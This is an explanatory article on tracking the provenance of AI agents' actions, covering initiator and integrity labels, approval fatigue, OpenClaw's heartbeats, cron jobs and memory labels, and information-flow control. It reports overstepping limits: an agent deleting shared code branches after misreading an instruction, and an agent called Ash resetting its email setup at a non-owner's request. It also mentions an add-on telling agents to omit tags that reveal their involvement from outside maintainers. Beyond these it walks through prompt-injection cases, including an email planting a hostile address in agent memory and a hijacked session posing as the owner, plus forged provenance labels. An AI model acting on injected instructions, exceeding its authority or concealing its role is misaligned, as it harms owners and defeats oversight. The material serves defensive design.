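# Tracking the provenance of AI agents' actions to decide how much oversight each needs

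## What does it mean to track where an agent's action came from?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a task by operating other software. It can search a mailbox, edit files, book meetings or move money, and it works out the steps as it goes instead of following a fixed script. *Action provenance* is the record of what started one of an agent's actions and what information shaped it. Nobody can closely review everything an agent does, and knowing where actions came from might help people choose which ones to review. A payment that the owner explicitly requested needs less scrutiny than one the agent makes to a stranger because of an email from that stranger, even if the bank receives the same kind of instruction both times.

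### How an agent acts

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how an agent works as a loop. A conversation opens with the developer's standing instructions and a message from the user. The application sends this conversation to the model, along with a list of the available tools and the inputs each one takes. The model can answer with text for the user or with a *tool call*, which is a request that software carry out an operation, such as sending an email, with inputs (called arguments) that the model fills in. The application runs the call, adds the result to the conversation and sends the longer conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model answers with text. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, gives the example of an agent filing receipts from a business trip. If the expense system rejects a hotel charge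 for exceeding the nightly cap, the rejection is included in the model's next input, and the agent may stop to ask whether it should fetch the company's expense policy.

In this loop, the model only produces text. The application sends the email or moves the money, so ordinary code can still refuse a request before the application carries it out. The application marks each message as coming from the developer, the user, the model or a tool, but it then turns the whole conversation into one long string for the model to read. The owner's request and a stranger's email end up in the same text, and only the model's training keeps it from treating a sentence in the email as an order.

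Many tool calls, such as looking up Tuesday's appointments, can do little harm whatever prompted them. A *consequential action* is a tool call whose effects leave the agent, last beyond the session or are hard to undo, such as inviting six people to a meeting. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) uses nearly the same definition but also includes any change to data that somebody else will later read. Under its rule, adding an entry to the agent's schedule is consequential even though nothing visible happens that day. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) estimates that 0.8% of roughly a million tool calls sampled at that company were irreversible. The figure is rough because one of Anthropic's own models classified the calls one at a time, without seeing the customer's wider system. The share of consequential actions must be larger, since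 many actions whose effects leave the agent can still be reversed.

In a *prompt injection*, an agent follows instructions hidden in material it reads. In one harmless case, reported by the Daily Dot, Cameron Mattis put a line in his LinkedIn profile telling AI tools to include a recipe for flan, and a recruiter's software read the profile and emailed him the recipe. An attacker could use the same method to request the recruiter's last fifty messages. Agents can also do damage without an attacker. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists overeagerness and honest mistakes alongside prompt injection, and mentions an agent that deleted branches of shared code after misreading an instruction.

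So products ask before acting. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GitHub's Copilot Chat, which reads files freely but waits for *approval*, a person's permission for one specific action, before other tool calls. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found approval prompts in 15 of 21 agent products and points out that one request to reorganise some code can trigger dozens of them, and people stop reading them. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers each saw one plainly dangerous command among routine ones, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic was arguing for its own automated replacement,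 and the testers had no projects of their own at stake, so a person guarding a bank account may do better, but these limitations don't explain the decline over a session as easily. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) concludes that a guard that asks about everything can be less safe than one that asks five times, because the routine questions use up the attention needed for the dangerous one. Attackers may come to rely on this. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), work at Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers out. Provenance might let products ask less often without missing the dangerous request, and in one set of tests by Kolluri and colleagues, even basic labels cut the number of approvals by up to a factor of 1.5.

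### Two questions about one action

The recruiter, or the recruiter's software, started the email with the flan recipe, and Mattis's profile was part of the information that shaped it. Both are correct answers to where the email came from, but someone who had only the recruiter's name would have no idea why the message contained a recipe.

Provenance researchers had separated these questions long before language models could act as agents. *PROV-DM* (2013), a general provenance vocabulary from the web standards body W3C, has one relation for the trigger that starts an activity and another for the things the activity uses. In its example, an email sets off a discussion. One statement records that the email started the discussion. If the participants also draw on the email's content, a second statement must record that, because the two relations are "orthogonal", meaning that neither can be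 inferred from the other.

The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction to agents. It uses "Trigger" for what caused a step and "Depend-on" for what shaped the step's arguments or the way it ran. When the surrounding software launches a step because a timer went off, it can log the cause. But influence on a step's content never appears directly in a log. Somebody has to infer it, for instance by running the agent again with one document removed to see whether it still does the same thing, or by tracking where information goes inside the agent.

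A person can start an agent's run while someone else controls what the agent does. Costa and colleagues describe an employee who asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of those emails contains an attacker's instruction to send the top message in the mailbox to an outside address. If the model complies, it sends that message because of the attacker's instruction, even though the employee started the run.

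That case at least leaves a visible sign, an extra email that no one requested. Maloyan and Namiot construct a case that leaves none. An email recommends a "daily health-check" and includes a web address where the results should be sent. The agent stores a summary of the email, including the address, in its memory. Days later, the owner asks the agent to set up the health check from that email, and it does so using the attacker's address. Maloyan and Namiot traced this path through the source code of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs continuously on its owner's computer; they do not report a real victim. OpenClaw reserves its scheduling tool for the owner, but this restriction doesn't prevent the attack because the software treats the call as the owner's own. The call is the owner's in the sense that the owner wanted a health check, but the owner never chose the address, and the tool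 name shown on the screen doesn't indicate where the address came from.

An action can also need little oversight even though nobody specifically asked for it. Anthropic had a model score individual tool calls from its sample from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, meaning how far the agent seemed to operate without explicit human instructions. It then grouped similar calls and averaged each group's scores. Routine system monitoring during *heartbeats*, recurring runs in which an always-on agent looks for things to do, averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Nobody requested each of those checks individually, and few people would want to approve them one by one.

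### One payment, four ways

An example helps distinguish the two questions. A household assistant has tools for mail, calendar and payments, and its owner owes a piano teacher £120 for the month's lessons. In each of the four situations below, the model makes the same call to the payment tool, with the teacher's name, the amount and an account number.

In the *requested payment*, the owner types "pay the piano teacher £120", and the assistant takes the account number from a list of payees that the owner filled in by hand. In the *scheduled payment*, a monthly job that the owner wrote in January, with the amount and account number included, runs on the first of the month without a new request. In the *self-started payment*, the assistant finds the owner's note that the teacher's bill is due on Friday during a routine check of the calendar, and decides to pay using the saved account number.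 In the *emailed-account payment*, the owner types the same request as in the first case and adds that the teacher has sent new bank details. The assistant searches the inbox, finds a message with an account number, and pays that account.

| Payment | What started it | What information shaped it |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | The owner's message | The owner's message and saved payee list |
| Scheduled | A monthly timer | The job the owner wrote in January |
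| Self-started | The assistant's own decision | The owner's calendar note and saved payee list |
| Emailed-account | The owner's message | The owner's message and an email from outside |

An approval prompt showing only the call would look the same to the owner in every case, unless they had memorized the teacher's account number. Two labels would distinguish the cases. An *initiator label* records whether a person, a schedule or the agent itself started an action. An *integrity label* records whether the information the action was based on came only from trusted sources.

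Neither mark can replace the other. A rule that checked only who initiated a payment would allow the one to the emailed account, since the owner asked for it, and might well hold up the scheduled payment, which has gone out without trouble since January. A rule that checked only the integrity of the information would catch the emailed account number. But it would allow the payment the assistant started itself, because the owner wrote everything the assistant read, even though the owner may have put that note in the calendar as a reminder to pay in cash.

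Small changes to the story change the answers. If the assistant had found the bill in the inbox instead of the calendar, nobody would have asked for the payment *and* an outsider would have supplied the reason for it. If the assistant had written the monthly job itself and copied the account number from an email, the payment would still run on schedule, but the money would go to whatever account was in the email.

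An integrity label records where a number came from, not whether it is right. The teacher may really have changed banks, in which case the payment to the emailed account is the only one of the four that reaches her, even though it is labelled untrusted. Trusted data doesn't guarantee a correct payment either. Costa and colleagues point out that models misread their users even when all the data is trustworthy, so a payment the user requested can still go out for the wrong amount, such as £1,200, with nothing untrusted in its history.

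### A record for later, or a check beforehand

Suppose the emailed account number belonged to a thief. The owner could trace the number to the email a week later, while going through the history with the bank, or just before the payment goes out. Both would count as provenance, but only tracing the number before the payment could prevent the loss.

Much of the older work was meant for reading records after the fact. W3C even named its relations in the past tense to show that they describe what has happened, not what may happen. An audit record can be long because there is time to study it, and an investigator can rerun the agent or ask a person to judge how one step led to another. But the record still has to contain the right links. Wang, Zhang and colleagues observe that an ordinary log may show that an agent opened a web page and later sent an email without showing whether the recipient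 came from the page, the user or the model. Asking the agent to explain itself is a poor substitute, since a model can cite a passage it never used or act on a stored memory it never mentions. The record may also be only as trustworthy as whoever keeps it, since the survey found no reports of protection against later tampering in the descriptions of the logging and provenance systems it compared.

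A label meant for use before an action contains much less information than an audit trail. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes labels that travel with data through the agent, and software that checks them before each tool call and then allows the call, blocks it or asks a person. Because the label must be ready before the outcome is known, it tends to be coarse and to treat data as suspect when in doubt. But the software can use it while the payment can still be stopped. Labels can also make approval requests more useful to a tired owner. Microsoft suggests dialogs that point out where the untrusted data came from, and "this account number came from an email" gives the owner something to check that a bare request to approve £120 does not. A system can also keep its labels for an audit trail, though a trail pieced together only after the payment cannot prevent it.

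A reviewer that checks an action before it runs may still lack information about where the action came from. The automated reviewer in Anthropic's coding tool examines risky calls before they run, but it receives only the user's messages and the tool calls. Anthropic removes the results that tools return so that hostile text in a file or web page cannot influence the reviewer. Anthropic acknowledges that, as a result, if the user never named a particular job, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up. A reviewer built the same way for the household assistant would receive the owner's request to pay the piano teacher and a call containing an account number, but nothing showing that the number came from an email.

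## How can actions started by a person, a schedule or the agent itself be told apart?

The software around a model can log whether a message or a timer started a run. But one message or timer can lead to dozens of tool calls, and whoever sent or set it may have had only some of them in mind. So knowing what started a run isn't enough to tell what started each action in it.

An action gets the label *person* when somebody with authority over the agent asked for it, *schedule* when a timer fired and the stored job called for it, and *agent* when the model chose it without a request or job calling for it. The labels apply to individual actions rather than whole runs. For example, a timer woke the household assistant to check the calendar, but no job included making a payment, so the payment it made gets the *agent* label.

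### Four awkward cases

Suppose the owner types "sort out this month's bills" and the assistant pays the piano teacher. The owner set the goal, and the assistant worked out that it required this payment. If every call in the run inherited the *person* label from the owner's message, the payment would have the same label as a gym membership that the assistant cancelled because it looked like a waste of money. If every step the assistant worked out were labelled *agent* instead, nearly everything would get that label, even opening the payee list. A record can avoid both problems by storing both that the owner started the run and that the assistant chose this step. The software can log who started the run, but a person or another model has to judge whether "sort out the bills" covers cancelling a gym membership, because that depends on what the owner meant.

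Suppose the assistant suggests paying the teacher early, and the owner clicks to accept. That approval may be all the authority the payment needs, but the payment was still the assistant's idea. In Anthropic's experiment with approval prompts, most testers let a dangerous command through, which is a good reason to record the suggestion and the approval separately. If a click changed the label from *agent* to *person*, suggestions the owner accepted in a hurry would look the same in the log as the owner's own requests.

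Requests can also come from other agents. If a calendar agent asks the household assistant to pay the teacher, the assistant can't tell from the wording whether the owner started the request. The label should be *person* if the owner told the calendar agent to get the teacher paid, and *agent* if the calendar agent decided on the payment itself. The household assistant can label the request reliably only if the calendar agent's software passes the label along in a form that the calendar agent's model can't forge. This is even harder to arrange when the two agents belong to different companies.

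An agent may also schedule a job for itself. Suppose the assistant decides in March, unprompted, to set up a monthly payment, and a timer triggers the payment on 1 April. The *schedule* label is accurate for April's payment but doesn't show that nobody asked for the job. Unless the job also carries a label for whoever created it, jobs that the agent thought of itself will look like ones the owner set up, and so will jobs that an attacker got the agent to create.

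### A scale with five levels

Bhamidipati (2026) proposes a finer scale, as part of what he calls decision provenance. It classifies each action by how close a person was to the decision:

- *Directed*: a person explicitly asked for this specific action.
- *Confirmed*: the agent proposed the action and a person approved it before it ran.
- *Inferred*: a person authorised a goal, and the agent decided that the action was necessary to reach it.
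- *Delegated*: another agent decided that the action was needed.
- *Autonomous*: no person triggered the work, and the agent acted on a standing policy, a schedule or a condition it was monitoring.

His example is a user who tells an agent to process a loan application. The agent reads the customer's record, checks the credit score and pulls the financial history, and all three steps are inferred. It then asks whether to approve the loan. If the user says yes, the approval is confirmed. If the user had directly told the agent to approve that loan, the approval would have been directed. An ordinary database log would show the same change in both cases, from pending to approved.

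Bhamidipati pairs the level with a separate "authority chain", because the level doesn't identify who was involved. The chain lists who originated the authority for an action, who exercised judgement and who carried it out. The scale measures only human involvement, so the level doesn't rise when other agents approve an agent's plan, however many agree.

Applied to the piano teacher's £120, the two schemes disagree about what is worth separating.

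| How the payment came about | Initiator label | Five-level scheme |
|---|---|---|
| The owner types "pay the piano teacher £120" | Person | Directed |
| The owner says "sort out the bills" and the assistant decides to pay | Person started the run, agent chose the step | Inferred |
| The assistant suggests paying and the owner accepts | Agent, plus an approval | Confirmed |
| Another agent asks for the payment | Whatever began the chain | Delegated |
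| A monthly job that the owner wrote | Schedule, created by a person | Autonomous |
| A monthly job that the assistant wrote | Schedule, created by the agent | Autonomous |
| The assistant finds a calendar note during a routine check and pays | Agent | Autonomous |

The five levels make useful distinctions while a person is present, and the three initiator labels need extra notes to make the same ones. Once the person has left, only one level applies. A monthly payment for which the owner specified the teacher, the amount and the account number is then classified the same way as a payment nobody foresaw, although most owners would be happy to let the first run and would want to hear about the second. The authority chain could record part of this difference by naming the owner as the originator of the monthly payment, but a rule based only on the level would miss it.

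The scheme is also untested as a control, though its five levels work as a vocabulary for the hard cases. Bhamidipati gives no procedure for software to tell a directed action from an inferred one, which is the same problem of interpretation that "sort out the bills" raises. He also has a commercial interest in the subject. *Governance is an architectural requirement* describes the gateway he is building to enforce policy on companies' use of language models, and in it he offers consulting on decision provenance, among other things.

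### Heartbeats and cron jobs in OpenClaw

Most of these cases arise in a working product, OpenClaw, the open-source agent that Maloyan and Namiot examined. OpenClaw can start work without a new message in two ways.

One is OpenClaw's heartbeat, which in April 2026 woke the agent every thirty minutes by default, or every hour with some kinds of login. The standard prompt was an instruction to read a checklist file called HEARTBEAT.md if there was one, follow it strictly and not revive tasks from earlier chats. If nothing needed attention, the model replied with a fixed code, which the software discarded so that the owner didn't get a message every half hour.

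The other is the cron job, named after the traditional Unix scheduler, which runs a task at a set time, such as preparing a briefing at seven every morning. According to OpenClaw's *Memory architecture*, a request like "remind me Friday" becomes a cron job as soon as the owner makes it, because models don't reliably remember to do things later. *How automations work* explains that the scheduler runs in OpenClaw's background process, outside the model. The software therefore doesn't have to rely on the model to report that a job fired.

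A single heartbeat can produce actions with any of the three labels. If the owner wrote "check for urgent email" in the checklist, the check is scheduled. The owner can also let the agent rewrite the checklist when it is out of date, and then the timer runs tasks the agent thought of. If the checklist file was missing, OpenClaw ran the heartbeat anyway and the model decided what to do, which is a clear case of the *agent* label. An owner could also trigger a heartbeat by typing a command, so some heartbeats were started by a person rather than the timer.

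The model received little of this information. OpenClaw flagged the run internally as a heartbeat but sent the prompt to the model as a user message. None of the usual message roles is meant for timers. Other developers have made the same choice. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes the Hermes agent's recurring prompt as a normal user turn in the same conversation. By default, OpenClaw's heartbeat also ran in the agent's main session, so the timer's prompt appeared in the same history as the owner's real requests, under the same role.

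OpenClaw has since moved towards schedules that people can inspect. By August 2026, its developers had removed a feature that inferred follow-up tasks from conversations, and told owners to create explicit jobs instead. By November, they had renamed cron jobs *Automations* and were turning heartbeat checks into ordinary jobs that an owner can list, edit or delete. An owner can read a stored job before it runs, which isn't possible when the model decides what to do in the moment.

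A stored job still needs limits on what it may do. The connected tools in an OpenClaw automation keep only the authority they had when someone created or reauthorised the automation, and OpenClaw checks that authority against current policy at every run. If someone asks for a job to run immediately in their conversation, it runs with its own authority and gains none of the extra powers that person may have.

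Approvals are looser, because one approval can cover several runs. When a scheduled run needs permission for a command, it waits for an answer, but OpenClaw also offers an "Always allow" button that creates a standing grant for later runs of that job. Unless the owner revokes the grant, a single click may authorise commands for months. "Confirmed" is accurate for the run the owner saw but overstates the owner's involvement in later ones.

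### How often was the agent acting alone?

An agent with a heartbeat doesn't necessarily do much by itself. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave OpenClaw agents their own email accounts and a shared chat server, and ran them in a laboratory for two weeks in February 2026. Twenty researchers talked to the agents and tried to break them. People started most of the agents' actions and gave most of the high-level direction.

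Actions that looked autonomous often had a person behind them. Cron jobs frequently failed until an OpenClaw upgrade on 10 February. Before then, most of the apparently autonomous actions involved someone noticing a failure, restarting a job or triggering a heartbeat by hand, for example by messaging the agent to check its email. If a log had recorded only "heartbeat", much of this work would have looked as if the agents had started it themselves. Shapira and colleagues give no percentage, and much of the pattern came from a fault that the upgrade fixed. But throughout the study, the agents rarely created cron jobs unless their owners told them to, and they tended to ask for detailed instructions even when told to act autonomously. The study used Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, and newer models may well start more actions on their own, so the finding is better evidence about how to label actions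 than about how today's agents behave.

One of the case studies shows that *person* is an incomplete label too. A researcher who didn't own an agent called Ash asked it to keep a secret, then pressed it to delete the email that contained the secret. Ash had no tool for deleting email. It eventually offered to reset its whole email setup, which it called a "nuclear" option. The researcher approved twice, and the reset cut Ash off from its mail. On the five-level scale, the reset counts as *confirmed* because the agent proposed it and a human approved it, but that human had no authority over the agent or its mailbox. The experiment went against OpenClaw's advice not to give outsiders direct access to an agent's chat channels, so a typical owner is less exposed than Ash's was. An initiator label still has to record which person it refers to and how the software identified them.

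### Messages that passed for the owner's

On 18 February 2026 OpenClaw's developers disclosed a flaw that came from labelling messages by role alone. OpenClaw can run several sessions at once, each with its own conversation, and its sessions_send tool lets an agent in one session send a prompt to another. According to GitHub's *GHSA-W5C7-9QQW-6645* (2026), OpenClaw stored those prompts as user messages and did not record where they came from. Neither the receiving session nor any program that later read the transcript could distinguish them from messages the owner had typed.

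The household assistant might have one session for reading incoming mail and another that can make payments. If a hostile email took over the mail session, that session could send "pay this account £120" to the payment session, and the instruction would appear to come from the owner. Security engineers call the payment session in this case a confused deputy, a program that uses its real authority for someone who has none. The attacker would first need some control over one session. GitLab's *GHSA-w5c7-9qqw-6645* (2026) rates the flaw's severity as high, at 7.1 out of 10, but describes no case in which anyone exploited it.

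Version 2026.2.13 fixed this by attaching a provenance field to each of these messages, marking it as coming from another session. OpenClaw stores the field with the message, and the developers changed the code that reads transcripts and builds memories to take it into account. The messages kept the role "user" because model providers' systems expect it. Since the model doesn't see the field, OpenClaw also began adding a line of text to tell it that the message came from another session. According to OpenClaw's *Transcript hygiene*, by November 2026 the line also stated that the message was not from the user and named the session, channel and tool it came from, where known.

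The field is the more reliable part of the fix, because code that checks it will treat the message as another session's whatever the message contains. The line of text works only if the model takes it into account, and a model that can follow an instruction hidden in an email can presumably also ignore a line warning about one. GitHub recommended that anyone who couldn't upgrade at once restrict sessions_send and never rely on the role alone to decide who had authority.

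A provenance field is reliable only if the software checks who fills it in. Six weeks later, GitLab's *GHSA-6xg4-82hv-cp6f* (2026) reported another OpenClaw flaw, which let a client program forge a provenance label, whereas the February flaw had come from a missing label. OpenClaw reserved certain provenance fields for one type of client, but it relied on the type each program declared when it connected. A different program could therefore claim to be the right type and write its own provenance.

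### OpenClaw's origin classes

OpenClaw's later documentation describes a broader set of labels, which it applies to the agent's memory. Each entry in the memory index has one of four origin classes:

- *Owner*: the owner typed it in a trusted channel.
- *Agent*: the agent derived it from the owner's content.
- *Untrusted*: it derives from outside material, such as web pages, tool output or other people in a group chat.
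- *System*: it is one of the software's own instructions, such as a heartbeat prompt or the opening text of a cron job.

OpenClaw never defaults to *owner* when it can't establish where something came from. Its code writes the origin classes into database columns, so a web page presented as a message from the owner stays untrusted.

These classes mostly record who wrote a piece of text, so they are closer to integrity labels than to initiator labels. The *agent* class means that the agent drew on what the owner said, not that it acted unprompted. A separate field, the session kind, is closer to an initiator label because it records whether a memory came from an interactive session, a cron job, a heartbeat or a sub-agent (a helper that the main agent starts).

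OpenClaw uses both fields to control what reaches the agent's long-term memory, which the agent normally loads at the start of each session. A background process that the developers call dreaming selects which recent notes to keep. It drops every *untrusted* and *system* entry before the candidates reach the model, however often the agent has looked those entries up. Sessions started by cron jobs, heartbeats and sub-agents supply no candidates. That rule guards against attacks and also stops always-on agents from filling their memories with copies of their own instructions and routine heartbeat messages.

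The developers list several gaps in the protection. OpenClaw's *Provenance* acknowledges that the exclusions don't prevent an agent with permission to edit files from writing to the memory file directly. A deliberate search can also return untrusted entries, although with a warning around them. In the July 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Memory architecture*, anything the agent wrote after reading a web page still took the class of whoever had sent the message, so a summary of a hostile page could count as derived from the owner. By October, material from the web made everything the agent wrote later in that turn untrusted, but only if a tool declared that its results came from the network. Reading a local file doesn't trigger this, even if the file is a saved copy of the same page.

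The biggest limitation is that these gates apply only to memory. If the household assistant reads an email and pays the account number in it during the same conversation, nothing has to pass through long-term memory, so the origin classes don't block the payment. They wouldn't help much afterwards either. OpenClaw's audit ledger records who acted, what kind of action it was and how it ended, but not the arguments of each call, so an owner could find the payment but not the account number.

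### Labels that the agent writes itself

In OpenClaw's memory system, code assigns the labels. OpenClaw's *Memory provenance plan* (August 2026) explicitly requires this even when a model merges several memories into one. The model proposes the merged text, and the surrounding code works out which sessions it came from.

ClawHub's *Agent Provenance*, a community add-on for OpenClaw, gives an agent a convention for recording changes to its workspace, including its own instruction files. The version-control system git stores the workspace's edit history as a series of commits, and the agent starts each commit's description with one of four tags: human-directed, agent-autonomous, heartbeat or cron. An owner can then check an instruction file's history to see which rules they asked for and which ones the agent added.

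Tagging takes little effort and addresses a real problem, because human and machine edits to a file soon become impossible to tell apart. But the agent picks the tag. A model that misreads a vague remark as an instruction will tag the change as human-directed, and a model following an injected instruction may do the same. The software could supply at least the heartbeat and cron tags from its own records. ClawHub also tells the agent to leave the tags off in outside software projects because they would reveal that an agent was involved, even though the maintainers of those projects would have to review its work.

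The add-on handles self-scheduled work better by requiring a date on every goal that the agent writes for itself. If the owner hasn't touched the goal after fourteen days, the agent is supposed to ask whether it still applies before continuing to follow it, so the goal lapses unless a person renews it.

### Three older labels

Web browsers, Linux and cloud computing services either had to work out what started an action before always-on agents existed or have adapted older controls to agents. Each uses a label that is hard to forge, but a genuine label can still end up on the wrong action, in a different way in each system.

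Advertisers once used web pages to open dozens of new windows, so the HTML standard, the common specification for web pages, now ties abilities such as opening a window to *user activation*, a record that the person has just clicked, tapped or pressed a key. The record expires within a few seconds, and opening a window uses it up, so one click can't open ten windows. A page's own code can simulate a click, but the browser marks simulated events as untrusted and grants no activation for them. The browser can't tell what the person meant, though. If a page places a misleading button under the cursor, the person's click still counts as activation. An expiry time of a few seconds wouldn't work for an agent, which may spend hours on one request, but a permission that is used up would work well. "Pay the piano teacher" could authorise one payment, and a second payment in the same run would need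 a new request.

The Linux audit system gives each process a login ID identifying the account that originally logged in, and every program started from that process inherits it. The ID stays the same when someone switches to the administrator's account, so the log still shows which person was behind an administrator's command. Changing the ID requires a special privilege, and a machine's owner can lock it so that nobody can change it once it is set. But the Linux component that sets the ID is meant for the cron scheduling service as well as for ordinary logins, so a scheduled job can carry the ID of someone who isn't at the computer. A coding agent that a developer starts from a terminal also inherits the developer's ID, as does every command the agent runs. The ID therefore shows which account is responsible, but not whether the person chose the command.

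Amazon Web Services (AWS) has newer labels meant specifically for agents. It runs servers that connect agents to its cloud services through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for giving models access to tools. AWS attaches condition keys, which are facts about a request that access rules can test, to every request that comes through these servers. The key aws:ViaAWSMCPService marks the request as having come through such a server, and aws:CalledViaAWSMCP identifies the server. A company can therefore let an employee delete stored files but refuse the same deletion, under the same employee's credentials, when it comes through an agent server. AWS adds the keys itself, so an agent can't leave them out of requests it sends this way. However, if the agent runs Amazon's ordinary command-line program with the employee's credentials, its requests are unmarked, just as the employee's would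 be. A deletion that the employee explicitly asked for is also marked if the agent sends it through the server. Because the keys identify only the path a request took, a company that wants to treat unmarked requests as human ones first has to close the other paths to its agents.

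## How do labels follow information through an agent?

An account number may pass from an email into a summary, then into the agent's memory, and then into a payment. *Information flow control* (IFC) tracks where the number came from by attaching labels to data, copying them to anything derived from that data, and checking them before the agent acts.

### Denning's lattice

In 1976 the computer scientist Dorothy Denning worked out the mathematics of the method in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*. Most systems of the time controlled who could open a file but not where its contents went next. Denning's model gave every file, variable and user a security class, now called a label, and defined which labels information could flow between. In one of her examples, a system holds medical, financial and criminal records. Medical information may flow only to places whose label includes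 "medical", and a report combining medical and financial information may flow only to places whose label includes both.

The model needs an order on the labels and a rule for combining them. A ⊑ B means that information labelled A may flow to a place labelled B, so labels higher in the order are more restrictive. Data that draws on both information labelled A and information labelled B gets the *join* of the two labels, written A ⊔ B, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as each. A set of labels with such an order and join is a lattice, apart from some technical conditions.

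Denning argued that these rules follow from what it means for information to flow. If information may go from A to B and from B to C, the rules must also let it go directly from A to C, since a program could get it there in two steps. And if a program could send the sum *a + b* somewhere that it couldn't send *a*, it could set *b* to zero and send *a* anyway. The structure also reduces the number of checks needed. If every step follows the order, the whole sequence does too, and one comparison with the joined label replaces a separate check for each source.

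The simplest lattice for integrity has two labels, with trusted ⊑ untrusted. Trusted data may go anywhere, including where the rules forbid untrusted data. The join of trusted and untrusted is untrusted, so if an agent writes a summary using even one sentence from a stranger, the whole summary is labeled untrusted. Data that becomes untrusted this way is called *tainted*.

A *confidentiality label* records who may read a piece of data. It can be a list of people, where a shorter list is more restrictive and the join keeps only the people on both lists. An agent can carry an integrity label and a confidentiality label as a pair, such as (untrusted, {Alex, Priya}), and join each half separately. Costa and colleagues also describe a more detailed integrity label that lists everyone who could have written the data. Its join is the union of the lists, because each new source adds possible authors.

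### Alex, Priya and Marco

Microsoft gives an example with no attacker in it. Alex asks an agent to handle the unanswered emails in an inbox. One is from Priya and contains a preview of the quarterly sales. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but isn't supposed to see them yet. The agent reads both emails and drafts a reply to Marco. Only Alex and Priya may read the first email, and only Alex and Marco may read the second, so the reply gets the label

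{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}.

Marco isn't on that list, so the agent can't send him the reply without review. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the list would have been {Alex, Marco}, and the agent could have sent the reply without review.

Even a reply that said only "Thanks, I'll get back to you next week" would get the label {Alex}, because the software can't detect whether the model drew on Priya's email and must treat the reply as if it had. But if the agent had answered Marco before opening Priya's email, the reply would have had the label {Alex, Marco}, and no person would have needed to look at it.

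### A labelled agent loop

Costa and colleagues add labels to the ordinary agent loop. Their simplest version keeps a *context label*, which is the combined label of everything the model has read so far in a run. This is how it would handle the household assistant's emailed-account payment:

1. The developer's instructions and the owner's request start out trusted and public, and so does the context label.
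2. The assistant searches the inbox. The mail tool returns a message with the label untrusted, readable only by the owner and whoever sent it.
3. The software adds the message to the conversation and joins its label to the context label, which is now untrusted as well.
4. The model reads the conversation and requests a payment. The software attaches the context label to the request and to each of its arguments.
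5. Before running the call, the software compares these labels with the policy for the payment tool. The policy requires trusted data, so the software blocks the payment or asks the owner.

If the payment did run, its result would get the join of the labels on the call, its arguments and any stored data the tool read. Anything the tool wrote to storage would get the same label.

In the fourth step, even the £120 becomes untrusted, although the owner typed it. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), following labels through a language model is still an unsolved problem, so the only safe assumption is that everything the model read affected everything it wrote. The paper warns of "label explosion", in which all data ends up with every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything. In the basic loop, the context label never becomes less restrictive during a run. If the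 assistant had read a shop's newsletter earlier in the same conversation, the software would also stop the requested payment, even though it goes to a saved account.

The results also depend on the labels data has when it enters. A tool can label parts of a result separately, for instance by marking the dates and amounts in a list of bank transactions as trusted but the reference text typed by the payer as untrusted. Broader defaults are easier to set up but more error-prone. Microsoft worked with GitHub on labels that mark files from private code repositories as trusted and files from public ones as untrusted. If a developer pastes a stranger's bug report into a private repository, the report is then labeled as trusted, and later checks won't detect the mistake.

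### Two policies

Kolluri and colleagues name two policies that they consider enough for most practical cases. One concerns integrity and the other confidentiality:

- *Trusted action*: the call may run only if the model decided to make it in a trusted context, and every argument that needs to be trusted is trusted. In the strictest form, the integrity part of L(call) ⊔ L(argument 1) ⊔ … ⊔ L(argument *n*) must be "trusted", where L(x) is the label of x.
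- *Permitted flow*: a call that sends data *d* to a set of recipients *R* may run only if every recipient may read the data, or R ⊆ readers(*d*).

A designer has to choose which arguments need to be trusted. The account number in a payment clearly does, but the body of a message often doesn't, since a summary of an email is supposed to contain what the email said. *Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) is a monitor that runs outside the agent and controls what leaves it. It therefore checks only the values that steer an action, such as the recipient of a message or the command to run.

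Permitted flow alone doesn't stop prompt injection. An injected instruction could still make the agent send Alex's manager a false report, as long as the manager is allowed to read everything that went into it. The policy does limit the damage, because the attacker can't use the agent to pass data to someone who isn't allowed to have it. Trusted action stops the injected report but lets the agent send confidential data to anyone, as long as the agent has read nothing untrusted.

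Kolluri and colleagues generally require trusted action for consequential tools, but let a tool that sends data out satisfy either policy. Microsoft does the same in a sample rule for posting messages. Under such a rule, if Alex's software labels emails from colleagues as trusted, the context is still trusted after the agent has read both messages, and the reply containing the sales figures goes to Marco without review. Costa and colleagues defend this by saying that a disclosure made in a trusted context can be assumed to be intentional. That is reasonable when the danger is an attacker, but Alex's agent leaks the figures by mistake. Requiring both policies would prevent the leak, but Alex would then have to answer a question each time he deliberately shared something with a new reader.

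### Endorsement and declassification

Joins only make labels more restrictive, so people need a way to make exceptions. *Endorsement* is a deliberate decision to treat untrusted data as trusted from then on. For example, the owner might phone the piano teacher, hear her read out the new account number and mark it as trusted. *Declassification* is a deliberate decision to let more readers see confidential data, as when Alex decides that Marco may see the sales figures. Both last longer than an approval, which covers one action. Once the owner has endorsed the teacher's number, the assistant could use it next month without asking again.

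Declassification should be possible only in a trusted context. If the model could declassify data in any context, an attacker could email the agent an instruction to add an outside address to the sales preview's readers and forward the preview there. If the model followed the instruction, the forwarding would pass the permitted-flow check because the attacker's address would now be on the list. Requiring a trusted context prevents this, since the email has already tainted the context by the time the model reads the instruction. Researchers call this restriction robust declassification. Endorsement needs a similar restriction, or an untrusted email could get the agent to mark it as trusted.

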